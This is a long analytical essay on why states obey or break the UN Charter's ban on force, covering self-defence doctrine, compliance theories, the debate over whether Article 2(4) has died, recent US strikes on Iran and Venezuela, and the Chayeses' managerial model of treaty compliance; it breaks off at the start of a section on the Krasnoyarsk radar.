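# Why States Obey, or Break, the Rules on the Use of Force

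## The ban on force and what it means to obey it

International law forbids states to attack or threaten one another. This rule, known as the prohibition on the use of force, is in the Charter of the United Nations, the treaty that founded the organisation in 1945. Its two exceptions are self-defence and force authorised by the UN Security Council. Nearly every state has accepted the Charter. No court or police force can make the strongest states obey it, but most states, most of the time, do not attack their neighbours. Lawyers and political scientists disagree about why. Some point to the harm a state would suffer from retaliation or a bad reputation, some to the rule's legitimacy, and some to the way international rules become part of the work of a government's own offices and courts. The disagreement matters most when a government believes that obeying could endanger its security. A government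 might believe this if it feared that a rival was about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### The rule and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter obliges all members to "refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of force", so a threat can break the rule even if no force follows. The article protects the territory and political independence of every state, and its closing phrase extends the ban to any other force inconsistent with the purposes of the UN.

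Article 51 preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". "Collective" means that other states may fight on the victim's side. A state that uses the right must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Article 42 allows the Council itself to use force by air, sea or land once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and considers sanctions inadequate. Because a threat is enough, the Council can lawfully act before any attack.

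The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A decision on anything but procedure needs nine votes, including the concurring votes of the permanent members, so a "no" from any one of them (the veto) defeats it. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is voting on peaceful settlement. An accused permanent member can therefore vote on enforcement and block action against itself.

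The other ways to enforce the ban also depend on a Council vote. If a state wins a case at the International Court of Justice and its opponent defies the judgment, the winner may ask the Council for help. The General Assembly, where all members sit, can recommend measures but cannot order military action, and it can expel a persistent violator only if the Council proposes it. Other states have no authority over the offender, though they may still choose to arm the victim, cut off trade or join the fighting at their own risk.

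### Striking first

Much of the legal argument about self-defence concerns states that use force before they are attacked. A state uses pre-emptive force against an attack it believes is about to happen, and preventive force to stop a rival from gaining a capability that might be dangerous later.

Israel has supplied the standard examples of force against an imminent attack and force against a more distant threat. In 1967 it attacked Egypt's air force after Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran. Deeks (2015) notes in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* that a number of scholars regard this as the classic case of force against an imminent attack. Israel met little criticism for it at the UN. On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, which at most might one day have helped Iraq build a nuclear bomb. The Security Council condemned the strike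 in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a "clear violation" of the Charter. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted for the resolution, according to the Council's voting record.

Writers use these labels differently. Deeks calls a response to an imminent attack "anticipatory" and reserves "pre-emptive" for an intermediate case, where a state acts against a tangible course of action that it expects to turn into an attack shortly. Her "anticipatory" force is therefore closest to pre-emptive force as defined above.

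On the strictest reading of Article 51, a state may not use force in self-defence until an attack "occurs". The international lawyers Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup took this view, which Deeks now counts as a minority position. The argument for it is that a clear line is harder to abuse than a vague one, and that a right to strike early encourages each side to strike before the other does. Those who accept force against an imminent attack rely on the word "inherent", which they take to preserve the right of self-defence as it stood before 1945. That older right included the test from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed into US territory and destroyed a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Under this test, the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The political scientist Michael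 Doyle, whom Deeks cites, observes that virtually no use of force in history has met it.

Most lawyers consider preventive force unlawful, partly because the threat is uncertain. An army on the border gives fairly good evidence of when and where an attack will come, but a half-built reactor gives very little. Waiting also leaves time for other means to work and for the adversary's real intentions to become clear. However, the United States argued in its 2002 National Security Strategy that where weapons of mass destruction are involved, a state that waits for certainty may lose its only chance to defend itself.

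That argument gained some support in 2007, when Israel destroyed a nearly complete reactor at al Kibar in Syria and other governments said almost nothing, though Syria was still some way from producing material for a weapon. Deeks considers whether states had grown more tolerant of early force against such weapons. She also lists other explanations: Syria had few friends and had built the reactor in secret with North Korean help, whereas Iraq had let international inspectors in. She does not think these differences explain everything, but one episode of silence is weak evidence for a change in the law.

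Preventive force is lawful if the Security Council authorises it, and in 2004 a high-level panel reporting to the UN Secretary-General advised states with good evidence for preventive action to present it to the Council. This advice is useless when the target is a permanent member, because the target would veto the proposal. On the majority view, then, a great power has no lawful way to destroy another great power's weapons programme before it matures.

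### Compliance, effectiveness and restraint

Compliance is conduct that matches a rule, whatever the reason for it. Iceland, which has no army, complies with the ban on invasion, but mostly for reasons other than the ban. Restraint by law is narrower and covers only conduct that would have been different without the rule. A state that never wanted to attack complies with the ban without being restrained by it.

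A rule can also restrain a state that breaks it. Suppose a government plans to bomb six sites, its lawyers object, and it bombs only one. It has broken Article 2(4), but five targets were spared because of the rule, and a tally of breaches would not record them. *Beyond Compliance* (Howse and Teitel, 2010) makes a broader criticism of the study of compliance. It argues that states bargain in light of rules and around them, and that a rule can shape the bargain without anyone "obeying" it in the ordinary sense. It adds that counting obedience presumes the rule has a stable, agreed meaning, when much of the dispute is over what it means. The disagreement over "inherent" and "occurs" in Article 51 is an example.

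Effectiveness is different from compliance. Bradford's annotated bibliography, *International Legal Compliance*, defines it as the degree to which a regime changes behaviour in line with the norms behind it. High compliance may only mean that the rule required little more than states would have done anyway. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to the quotas its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. For the ban on force, the measure of effectiveness would be how much it reduces war.

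The best-known claim about compliance comes from Henkin's *How Nations Behave*, which says that "it is probably the case that almost all nations observe almost all principles of ..." and meet almost all of their obligations "almost all of the time". People who repeat the claim tend to omit "it is probably the case that", though *The Engines of Compliance* (2012) includes it. The qualification is warranted. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) remark that, as far as they know, nobody has supplied any evidence for the claim, and they doubt that a statistical test could be built. They ask, for example, how Iraq's respect for Turkey's border should be weighed against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

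Iraq's compliance rate depends on what is counted. Iraq has six neighbours and launched wars against two of them, which gives a rate of two-thirds. If we instead count every day on which Iraq could have started a war, it did so on only two days, in 1980 and 1990, out of thousands. Neither figure is wrong, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. Neither figure shows whether Iraq ever wanted to invade Turkey, a NATO member with a large army. If it did not, its compliance on that border is like Iceland's.

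Chayes and Chayes raise the same objection against realists, who explain state conduct by power and interest. Realists hold that states keep their promises only while doing so serves their interests. Once realists count reputation and the goodwill of others as interests, they can explain almost any act of obedience as self-interest, and the claim becomes very hard to refute. The Chayeses conclude that both views are background assumptions, to be judged by their usefulness. Because they want to improve compliance with treaties, they assume that states tend to comply. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it does not establish what happened in any particular decision about war.

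Another difficulty with the realist test is that it counts law as mattering only if it makes states act against their interests. Howse and Teitel call this a curious standard for any legal system, since law itself creates interests, such as a reputation to protect. They also cannot see how a study would ever prove that a state had obeyed contrary to its perceived interest. The concept of restraint by law avoids these difficulties because it requires only that the rule made a difference. A government that holds back because a breach would anger its allies acts from self-interest, but the law has still restrained it if the allies would not have minded without the rule.

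### Three kinds of motive

In a hypothetical cabinet discussion of a strike on a rival's reactor, one minister warns that allies will close their bases and that the rival will hit back. Another says that a decent country does not do such things. The defence ministry's lawyers, who review every target list, have already removed some of the proposed targets.

The first minister is calculating consequences. Goldsmith and Posner (2021), in *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later*, try to explain as much of international law as they can by such calculation alone. They assume that states do what their leaders think best for the state, with no "compliance pull", a pressure to obey that comes from the rule itself. They concede that the model is deliberately reductive, but argue that no rival explains so much with such simple premises.

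The minister who spoke of decency is acting on a sense of what is proper. Such people want, among other things, to act lawfully, and they do not need a penalty to make them do so. Howse and Teitel think this is often true of individuals and even of governments.

The lawyers are following organisational routine. Chayes and Chayes point out that decisions use up scarce staff and attention, so offices save effort by following the established rule until something has clearly changed. Bureaucracies also run on standard procedures, and a treaty becomes one of them. An official who wants to break it openly has to make a strong case. This argument seems strongest for everyday business. Governments do pay attention to a question as urgent as whether to start a war, so routine probably affects how a government fights more than whether it fights.

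In practice these motives overlap. A minister may fear allies' anger partly because voters in those countries think the attack improper. Theories of compliance differ mainly in which motive they put first. Bradford sorts them into eleven clusters, including realism, reputational theory, legitimacy theory and an "organizational-cultural" group.

### Four questions for any theory

A mechanism that keeps fishing fleets within their quotas may do nothing in a war cabinet. Four questions bring out the difference:

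1. **Through whom does it work?** The answer may be foreign governments, a state's own officials, its courts or its voters. A mechanism that needs independent courts has little hold on a state without them.
2. **How much time does it need?** Habits and institutions form over years, while a government may decide on a strike within days.
3. **Does it need breaches to be visible?** Foreign governments cannot punish sabotage that they cannot trace. A lawyer inside the ministry may see the plan before it happens.
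4. **Does it survive very high stakes?** Some of the scholars whom Bradford surveys hold that cooperation is far easier in the "low politics" of trade and culture than in the "high politics" of war and peace. A government that thinks its survival is in question may write off costs that would otherwise have stopped it.

### What would count as evidence

Outcomes cannot show whether a government exercised restraint or merely complied, so the evidence has to come from how it reached its decision. The best sources are private minutes, memoranda and diaries that show someone raising a legal objection before the choice was made, and others treating it as a reason. The evidence is stronger if officials dropped or changed an option after the objection and no military or diplomatic problem also explains the change. It is also evidence of restraint if a government gives up surprise, delays an operation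 or settles for a weaker measure to stay within the rule, because governments seldom accept such disadvantages for something they do not value.

Public justifications are much weaker evidence that law influenced a decision to use force, because a government can offer one whether or not law played any part. Article 51 requires every state that claims self-defence to report to the Security Council, so lawful uses of force come with a legal argument, and unlawful ones usually do too. Self-defence can also be interpreted broadly. Goldsmith and Posner contend that the United States has stretched it so far that the exception now swallows the rule.

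The political scientist John Ruggie gave more weight to justifications. In a passage that Howse and Teitel quote, he argued that the reasons states give, and how other states respond to them, may show how robust a regime is better than overt behaviour does. This is a fair point about the rule as a whole. If governments still feel obliged to claim self-defence, and others still reject bad claims, the rule remains a shared standard, though this doesn't show that it changed any particular decision to attack.

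Private records also have faults. Governments open their archives decades late, and some never do. Officials may use a legal argument to support a position they hold for other reasons. Options that nobody raised are the hardest to study. If everyone in the room took an attack to be out of the question, it will not appear in the minutes, and the historian cannot easily tell whether law, morality or lack of interest kept them from considering it.

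## Whether the ban on force is still in effect

Lawyers have argued since at least 1970 over whether Article 2(4) is a dead letter. The argument revives after each large breach. It did so after the Iraq war of 2003 and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and again after the United States attacked Iran and Venezuela in 2025 and 2026. The case against the rule has four premises:

1. States break it often.
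2. The strongest states break it most.
3. Those who break it go unpunished.
4. A rule that states treat in this way no longer binds them, or at least no longer guides them.

The first three premises are factual, and the record only partly supports them. The last is about the nature of law, and it conflates two claims, that a rule is binding and that it guides behavior. A speed limit that every driver ignores doesn't guide how anyone drives, but it still binds them all because a court could fine any of them.

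### Breaches and their punishment

The international lawyer Thomas Franck gave the debate its name with *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* (1970). His cases came from both sides of the Cold War and included American operations in Lebanon, Vietnam and the Dominican Republic and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. The superpowers had defended themselves in similar terms. President Johnson said the United States wanted to help prevent another Communist state in the hemisphere, and the Soviet ambassador told the Security Council that Czechoslovakia was a matter for the socialist states alone. Franck concluded that states, above all the superpowers, had usually put national self-interest ahead of the treaty.

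Louis Henkin replied in 1971 that Article 2(4) had been badly damaged but was still in effect. He argued that it had been a real norm of behaviour and had deterred violations. He shared Franck's wish to change how governments and individuals think about force, but saw no need to declare the rule dead first. The weak point in his reply is the claim about deterrence. When a government decides against an attack, there is no evidence of why unless someone recorded the reason, so Henkin could not cite deterred attacks as Franck could cite the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia.

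Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University and a prominent critic of the rule, has tried to count the breaches. Between 1945 and 1999, he notes, 126 of the UN's 189 members fought in 291 conflicts between states, which killed more than 22 million people. But his count of states includes those that were defending themselves, as Kuwait was when Iraq invaded it in 1990.

The standard datasets have the same problem. Muharemović (2026), in *Was the Prohibition of the Use of Force Ever Operationally Binding*, reviews them and warns that none separates lawful from unlawful force. The Correlates of War project records any threat, display or use of military force, even the boarding of a ship, and includes wars that the Security Council authorised. Another widely used count, from research institutes in Uppsala and Oslo, found 61 armed conflicts in 2024, the most since its records begin in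 1946. It counts any conflict with at least one state on either side and at least 25 battle deaths in the year, so it includes civil wars, which Article 2(4) does not govern. These counts show that organised violence is common, but they cannot be used to calculate how often states comply with the ban.

The strongest states undoubtedly break the rule. Muharemović lists Soviet invasions of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, American invasions of Grenada and Panama, NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Russia's seizure of Crimea and later attack on the rest of Ukraine. It is harder to say whether they break it more than other states do, because he chose only cases of apparent breach by permanent members of the Security Council. Franck's list also included India and North Korea. Strong states also have more opportunities to break the rule, because they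 have the means, such as long-range aircraft, to attack distant countries.

Some states have been punished for using force. A coalition with Security Council authority drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, and Western governments imposed heavy sanctions on Russia after 2022. Lieber Institute's *The Ban on Force or the System* (2025) lists other consequences, from severed trade to court proceedings, but notes that they are often slow, politically biased or ineffective. No permanent member has suffered military enforcement by the Council, and none will while it holds a veto. So the premise that states break the ban with impunity is roughly true of the five permanent members, as far as the UN is concerned, but false as a claim about all states.

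### Can a rule die of disuse?

In November 2002, when an American attack on Iraq was expected, Glennon argued in a newspaper article that states had broken the ban so often that "it would not be unlawful to attack Iraq, even without Security Council approval". In *Is the U.S. Practice of Using Force Changing International Law?*, Marcelo Kohen called this a radical assertion without a solid foundation in legal reasoning.

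Franck returned to the subject after the invasion of Iraq and concluded that "Article 2 (4) has died again, and, this time, perhaps for good" (quoted in Paulus, *The War Against Iraq and the Future of International Law*, 2004). He blamed a deliberate American plan to disable international institutions. Glennon, who thought no government was at fault, argued that the Security Council had failed because of geopolitical forces "too strong for a legalist institution to withstand" (in an essay summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *UNdone*, 2003).

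Paulus was less sure that Iraq had been a defeat for the law. Millions of people marched to uphold it, and the elected members of the Council withstood American pressure and denied the United States and Britain even a simple majority. The two governments did offer a legal argument, saying that Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire and so revived the Council's old permission to use force. The Council had indeed found Iraq in "material breach" and threatened "serious consequences", but it had not expressly authorised an attack, and Paulus did not think its silence could be treated as permission.

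In a 2005 article, Glennon turned his view into a general theory of desuetude, the lapse of a rule through non-enforcement or non-compliance. *Michael Glennon's "How International Rules Die"* (Anderson, 2005) reproduces the article's abstract and conclusion. International rules rest on the consent of states, and Glennon thinks states' actions are more reliable evidence of consent than their words. Under his theory, when violations become excessive, a new rule replaces the old one and leaves every state free to act as it likes. Some rules do seem to have lapsed this way. Anderson's example is a requirement in the Third Geneva Convention that captors pay prisoners of war a small sum in Swiss francs, which has faded with little objection.

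Glennon (2004), in *Remarks by Michael J. Glennon*, admits that it is hard to say how many violations are too many, but replies that lawyers face the same difficulty whenever they ask when a practice has become custom. He also has a good argument against colleagues who accept part of his method. Some of them say that decades of state practice have loosened Article 51, so that a state no longer has to wait for an armed attack. Glennon asks why, if practice can loosen this exception to the ban, the same practice has not destroyed the ban itself. The question is awkward for anyone who wants to widen the exception and keep the ban, but not for those who read Article 51 strictly, since they deny that practice has changed either provision.

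O'Connell (2025) rejects the method. She grants that if law were only what states consent to, breaches this widespread and serious could make the ban disappear. But she argues that the ban is a peremptory norm of natural law, a rule that holds whatever states agree among themselves, and that violations do not weaken it. This argument settles the question only for readers who believe in natural law.

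A better answer asks, as Glennon does, what states have consented to. The International Court of Justice gave it in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had mined Nicaraguan harbours and supported the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and it claimed to be acting in collective self-defence. In finding that the United States had violated the ban, the Court had to decide whether the ban could still be customary law when states so often broke it. As Muharemović summarises the Court's reasoning, a state that breaks a rule but claims an exception within it confirms the rule. Similarly, a driver who tells the police that he was rushing someone to hospital accepts that there is a speed limit. Even an insincere excuse shows what standard he expects the police to apply.

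This reasoning may protect the validity of the rule too well. A government could attack a neighbour every year and leave the law intact by claiming self-defence each time. Muharemović accepts the reasoning but thinks great powers have stretched the exceptions until a lawyer could fit almost any attack into one of them. They have claimed the right to strike early, to hit armed groups in countries "unwilling or unable" to deal with them, and to intervene for humanitarian reasons. Other states can then make the same claims. An independent commission called NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo "illegal but legitimate", and Russia later cited Kosovo to defend its actions in Georgia and Ukraine. A rule can remain law despite this but lose much of its determinacy, meaning how clear it is what the rule forbids.

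### Conquest

The best evidence that the ban has had some effect is the decline of conquest. Before 1928, when most of the major powers signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact renouncing war, a state could lawfully go to war to settle a dispute and keep what it won. Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, observe that conquest was once common and is now rare, that no UN member has ceased to exist because of it, and that states now seldom use the threat of force to obtain treaties. Muharemović, who is much more sceptical about the ban, also finds in the conflict data that conquest and formal annexation declined after 1945, although military coercion in general did not.

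There are exceptions, and how many depends on what is counted. Ginsburg (2022), in *Article 2(4) and Authoritarian International Law*, names Morocco in Western Sahara, Turkey in northern Cyprus and Israel in the West Bank, and says such cases typically involved states whose status was new or contested. Russia got around the norm in Georgia by recognising breakaway regions as independent instead of annexing them. China has built bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. Counting only states that ceased to exist would miss all of these cases, and measuring the area taken would give the reefs almost no weight.

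None of this shows the law caused the decline. Nuclear weapons arrived at about the same time as the Charter, and trade between states grew enormously afterwards. Muharemović thinks these explain the fall in conquest at least as well as the ban does, and he puts the burden of proof on those who credit the law. He also cites the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who tested the long peace after 1945 against the record back to 1816 and found no statistically significant departure from it.

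Nuclear deterrence, though, is a poor explanation for restraint in much of the world. It may account for the absence of war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but most pairs of neighbours have no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally who would fight over their border. It also does not readily explain why states stopped annexing territory but kept bombing and invading one another. A rule that was especially clear about borders would fit that pattern, but so would the theory that conquered populations have become too expensive to govern. Hathaway and Patrick accept that deterrence and trade played a part, and add that law shaped how states used both.

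The ban has been much weaker against other kinds of force. Ginsburg finds the norm against overthrowing a foreign government less clear than the norm against taking its land. Hathaway and Patrick say governments have often been more permissive about counterterrorism raids, humanitarian interventions and limited strikes on the weapons programmes of so-called rogue states.

### Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025

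One such strike came on 22 June 2025, when the United States bombed the Iranian nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel had begun a war with Iran earlier that month. Muharemović describes the American justification as anticipatory self-defence against a future nuclear threat, but in its letter to the Security Council on 27 June, the United States claimed that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel.

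The legal ground a state chooses for using force matters. In 1981, when the Security Council condemned Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor, the United States held that another state's military capacity "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". It has never formally adopted preventive self-defence as a legal theory. Its lawyers did not do so even in 2025, when the targets were exactly those a state would choose for a preventive strike.

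The American claim of collective self-defence had a gap. A state may join in another's self-defence only if the other is lawfully defending itself, and Just Security's *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran* (2025), by a lawyer who had helped draft earlier such letters, objected that this one did not identify an armed attack by Iran on Israel. Some of Israel's defenders replied that the two countries were already in an armed conflict, so Israel's attack was not a first use of force. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law pointed out that starting from this premise leaves Article 2(4) out of the analysis. Iran's ambassador, in a letter published by IRNA (2025), called the American justification baseless and legally flawed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of a dangerous escalation.

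### Venezuela, January 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces struck Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and took them to New York to face charges including narco-terrorism. At least 32 Cuban security personnel died. President Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela until a transition.

Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, treated Maduro as a fugitive and the raid as law enforcement. Muharemović considered this more radical than stretching self-defence. A state that pleads an exception at least admits that the rule applies, but a state that relabels a military raid as an arrest denies it, so the Nicaragua reasoning does not apply. Leila Sadat, a professor of international criminal law, similarly told the International Bar Association for *The new age of aggression* (2026) that the administration was rejecting the law, not stretching it.

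The US government has not yet claimed that it needs no legal justification for the operation. According to the International Bar Association's article, the White House repeatedly denied that the operation was illegal and also defended it as lawful self-defence. Muharemović himself reports a fallback argument that drug trafficking by Maduro's government amounted to an armed attack. Together these form a defence in the alternative, that the raid was not force and that, if it was, it was justified. Neither part is persuasive. Marc Weller, writing for the think tank Chatham House, concluded that the raid was a use of force whatever the US government called it and that trafficking is not an armed attack. Nearly all the international lawyers who commented agreed.

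Governments divided along political lines. Russia, China, the Non-Aligned Movement and much of Latin America condemned the raid in the Security Council, and Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Uruguay jointly rejected it. Britain did not condemn it. France and Germany called for respect for international law without criticising the United States directly. DW's *Iran war* (2026) reports that UN human rights rapporteurs called the raid a "grave" and "deliberate" breach of Article 2(4). Guterres warned that "the law of the jungle" was replacing the rule of law.

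### The attack on Iran, February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, on a far larger scale than before. The opening strike killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The campaign, which the United States called Operation Epic Fury, went on to hit commanders, missile production, air defences and nuclear-related sites. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at US bases in the Gulf.

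Under the Charter, a state that uses force must justify it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses. The United States sent its letter under Article 51 on 10 March. McBrien (2026), in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*, quotes its central claim that the attacks were "necessary and proportionate actions in exercise of the inherent right of self-defense". The United States also invoked the collective self-defence of Israel, described the situation as an international armed conflict already under way, and said that any judgement of how imminent the threat was had to consider decades of Iranian conduct, going back to the seizure of the US embassy in 1979.

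The most detailed criticism came from the lawyer who had taken apart the 2025 letter. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) makes several objections:

- **No armed attack.** The letter listed attacks by Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and others, without explaining how the law makes them Iran's own.
- **No imminent threat.** Shortly before the war Rubio had said that Iran was not enriching uranium. The director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned in March, writing that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation".
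- **No necessity.** The Omani mediators expected technical talks to resume the following week.
- **No continuing war.** The American defence secretary had said in June 2025 that the earlier strikes produced a ceasefire and ended the war.

The State Department answered on 21 April with a fuller legal statement, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), which the Jewish Virtual Library reprints. The department based its case almost entirely on the claim of a continuing war and expressly said it was not relying on imminence. It wrote that Iran had attacked Americans through its proxies for years and had fired missiles directly at Israel in April and October 2024. It considered the pause after June 2025 too unstable to count as the end of hostilities. It also argued that a state already fighting lawfully in self-defence need not show again before each operation that an attack is imminent.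 *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) relies on the same principle and reports the view that the conflict dates from 1979.

The principle comes from a 2016 speech about armed groups by Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser. The department extends it to states in a single sentence. This matters because states can be hostile for generations, with long quiet intervals. If a few exchanges of fire mean that a war legally continues through those intervals, each side may attack whenever it chooses and call it a continuation. Just Security uses Ukraine to illustrate the problem. Russia had been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, yet nobody outside Moscow's circle thinks that this made the 2022 invasion lawful. A later reply in Just Security called the continuing war a "red herring", since the department had still not shown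 an armed attack by Iran that would justify force in self-defence.

In a footnote, the department's lawyers came closer to endorsing preventive self-defence than the American government had in 1981. They wrote that the last effective chance to protect a population from a hostile state's nuclear weapons comes before that state has them, and that a rule requiring states to wait would make self-defence futile. They offered this as context and did not base their case on it. Most lawyers had rejected the same argument in the case of Osirak, but it now appears in an official legal statement.

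Lawyers were almost unanimous that the war violated the Charter. More than a hundred experts signed a letter calling it "a clear violation", The Jerusalem Post reported, and the International Bar Association and Guterres reached the same conclusion. Governments were much less critical. Canada and Australia supported the operation, and France and Germany condemned only Iran's counter-strikes. Two Israeli scholars, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, described a "momentous gap" between the lawyers and the diplomats, and raised the possibility that the Charter's rules on force had effectively ceased to apply to the United States and its allies.

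That gap is a more serious problem for the rule than a bad American argument, because international law is made by states rather than professors. The Nicaragua reasoning deals with a state that breaks the rule and offers an excuse, but it assumes that somebody is in a position to reject the excuse. Governments may have stayed silent because they disliked Iran or feared the United States, not because they agreed, much as they had their own reasons for saying little when Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. Even so, their silence makes it easier for the next state that breaks the rule to offer an excuse.

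Some allies did act on the law. According to Just Security, Spain and, at least at first, Britain limited their military cooperation to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal. European leaders later refused to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz by force. The fighting also created further legal problems. In *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter*, Finucane and Ingber (2026) argue that American attacks on neutral ships during the blockade of Iran point to violations against four countries.

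There is little sign that the law held the United States itself back. According to reports, Trump came close to attacking Iran in January but waited because Israel and the American regional command did not think their defences were ready for retaliation. The date of the February attack reportedly depended on a chance to kill Khamenei.

### Valid law, uneven restraint

On the evidence so far, Article 2(4) is still legally valid. No permanent member has argued that the rule is irrelevant, and each has kept claiming exceptions to it, even when the claims were absurd. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and five voted against. Many of the 141 were not democracies, and Ginsburg takes the vote as a sign that the rule was recovering, as it had after earlier declarations that it was dead. His article predates the American operations of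 2025 and 2026, which drew a much weaker response. But Glennon's theory requires states to consent generally to unlimited freedom of action, and a weak response falls well short of that.

The ban on force probably restrains most states, though the size of the effect is unknown. Muharemović believes that it has meaningfully constrained most of the 188 UN members outside the five permanent members of the Security Council. He adds that many of them lack the means to attack anybody, have strong neighbours or depend on trade, and that nobody can cleanly separate these causes from the law. The decline of conquest is the best reason to think that the law has an effect of its own.

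Muharemović argues that the ban has only ever been a weak constraint on great powers. When they use force, they have to justify it, and they strain their alliances and lose some diplomatic goodwill, but in his view the ban has never been enough to stop one from using force when it considered this vital. He traces this weakness to the Charter, which gave the states most able to wage war a veto over any response. He sees what others call the erosion of the rule as the gradual effect of a flaw that was there in 1945.

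The strongest reply to Muharemović is that his method could not have detected restraint, because every case he studies is an apparent breach. A president who considered an attack and dropped it, partly because the lawyers objected or an ally would have closed its bases, would not appear among his cases. Muharemović acknowledges this and accepts that the ban may have contributed to restraint on other occasions. Hathaway and Patrick similarly say that the ban's main achievements may be things that did not happen. Muharemović's conclusion also depends partly on his definition of a strong constraint, which requires credible enforcement that reliably deters the most powerful potential offenders. The ban can hardly meet that standard when a veto can block its enforcement.

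Glennon's cases show that the ban alone is not enough to stop a great power whose leaders have decided to attack. His view of the facts is closer to this position than his talk of dead rules suggests. He accepts that a failed rule can still influence governments, and declines to call Article 2(4) law only because he thinks its influence is too small. He also expects international rules to matter least on what he calls "nerve-center questions of national survival", and more in trade, transport and communication. To learn whether the law has ever changed a great power's decision when its leaders were undecided, researchers would need to study archival records of cases in which leaders seriously considered an attack and did not order one.

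## The managerial model of treaty compliance

Abram and Antonia Chayes, two American lawyers who had both held senior government posts, developed the managerial model to explain compliance with regulatory treaties, which manage a continuing problem such as pollution, tariffs or the size of nuclear arsenals. The ban on force is a different kind of rule. They presented the model in "On Compliance" and expanded it in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). In their view, a breach of a regulatory treaty is usually a problem to solve rather than an offence to punish. The state may have read an unclear text in its own favour, or it may lack the means or the time to do what it promised. Consultation and practical help should therefore do more good than sanctions, which are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

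### Why states would tend to comply

The model assumes that states are inclined to keep their treaties, partly because of bureaucratic routine. Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty reflects the interests of the states that sign it, since it binds only those that consent and a government works out what it wants before consenting. Before the ozone negotiations that led to the Vienna Convention of 1985, the US State Department cleared the American position with nine other bodies, including the Department of Energy and NASA. Officials who negotiate a treaty often have to run it later, which gives them a reason to seek rules their government can accept. Where breaches are endemic, the Chayeses suspect that the original bargain was bad.

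The Chayeses' third reason is a sense of obligation. If the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence with no treaty against it, they argue, the United States would have made some limited military or political response. Building the same system in breach of a treaty would have provoked hostility across the board and endangered cooperation for years. For them, the strongest circumstantial evidence of this sense of obligation is the care governments take in drafting treaties, which would be pointless if nobody expected treaties to constrain anyone.

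This evidence shows that governments expect treaties to matter, but not that they feel a duty to obey them. A government that feared only retaliation would draft treaties just as carefully. The missile example doesn't show a sense of duty either, because it is about the anger of the injured party, which a calculating government would also take into account.

### Three sources of breach

The Chayeses write that "only infrequently" is a treaty violation a "willful flouting of legal obligation". They offer little proof. They appeal to general familiarity with foreign affairs, and cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane of two centuries of American foreign relations. Keohane found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. They attribute most other breaches to three causes:

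- **Ambiguity.** The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbade import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their own sales. Whether this broke the agreement was open to argument.
- **Incapacity.** A state that promises to cut sulphur emissions needs laws, inspectors and money to control its power stations and drivers. Four years after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half its members had fully met their duty to report consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise.
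- **Time.** Economies change slowly, so a count of breaches at any one moment can mislead. The ozone treaties began in 1985 with no substantive obligations, moved in 1987 to a 50 per cent cut in the main chemicals, and in 1990 to a complete phase-out.

The Chayeses treat these as defences a lawyer might plead. If the other parties accept the plea in good faith, there has, strictly speaking, been no violation.

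Each cause of noncompliance has its own remedy. Better procedures for settling disputes deal with ambiguity, and technical and financial help deals with incapacity. Transparency, which lets the parties see what each is doing, brings national policies into line over time. The remedies come together in what the Chayeses call "jawboning". The other parties ask a state to explain its conduct, examine the explanation and rule out its excuses one by one, until it must either conform or openly defy the rule. The Chayeses consider this "a very uncomfortable position for even a powerful state". They do not expect perfect compliance, and compare a treaty to a highway speed limit that the police let drivers exceed by ten miles an hour.

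### The Krasnoyarsk radar

One of the Chayeses' main examples is a breach that fits none of their three causes. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles. Article VI(b) allowed each country to deploy new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward", as Nitze and Timbie quote it in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, written for the US Secretary of State, George Shultz.

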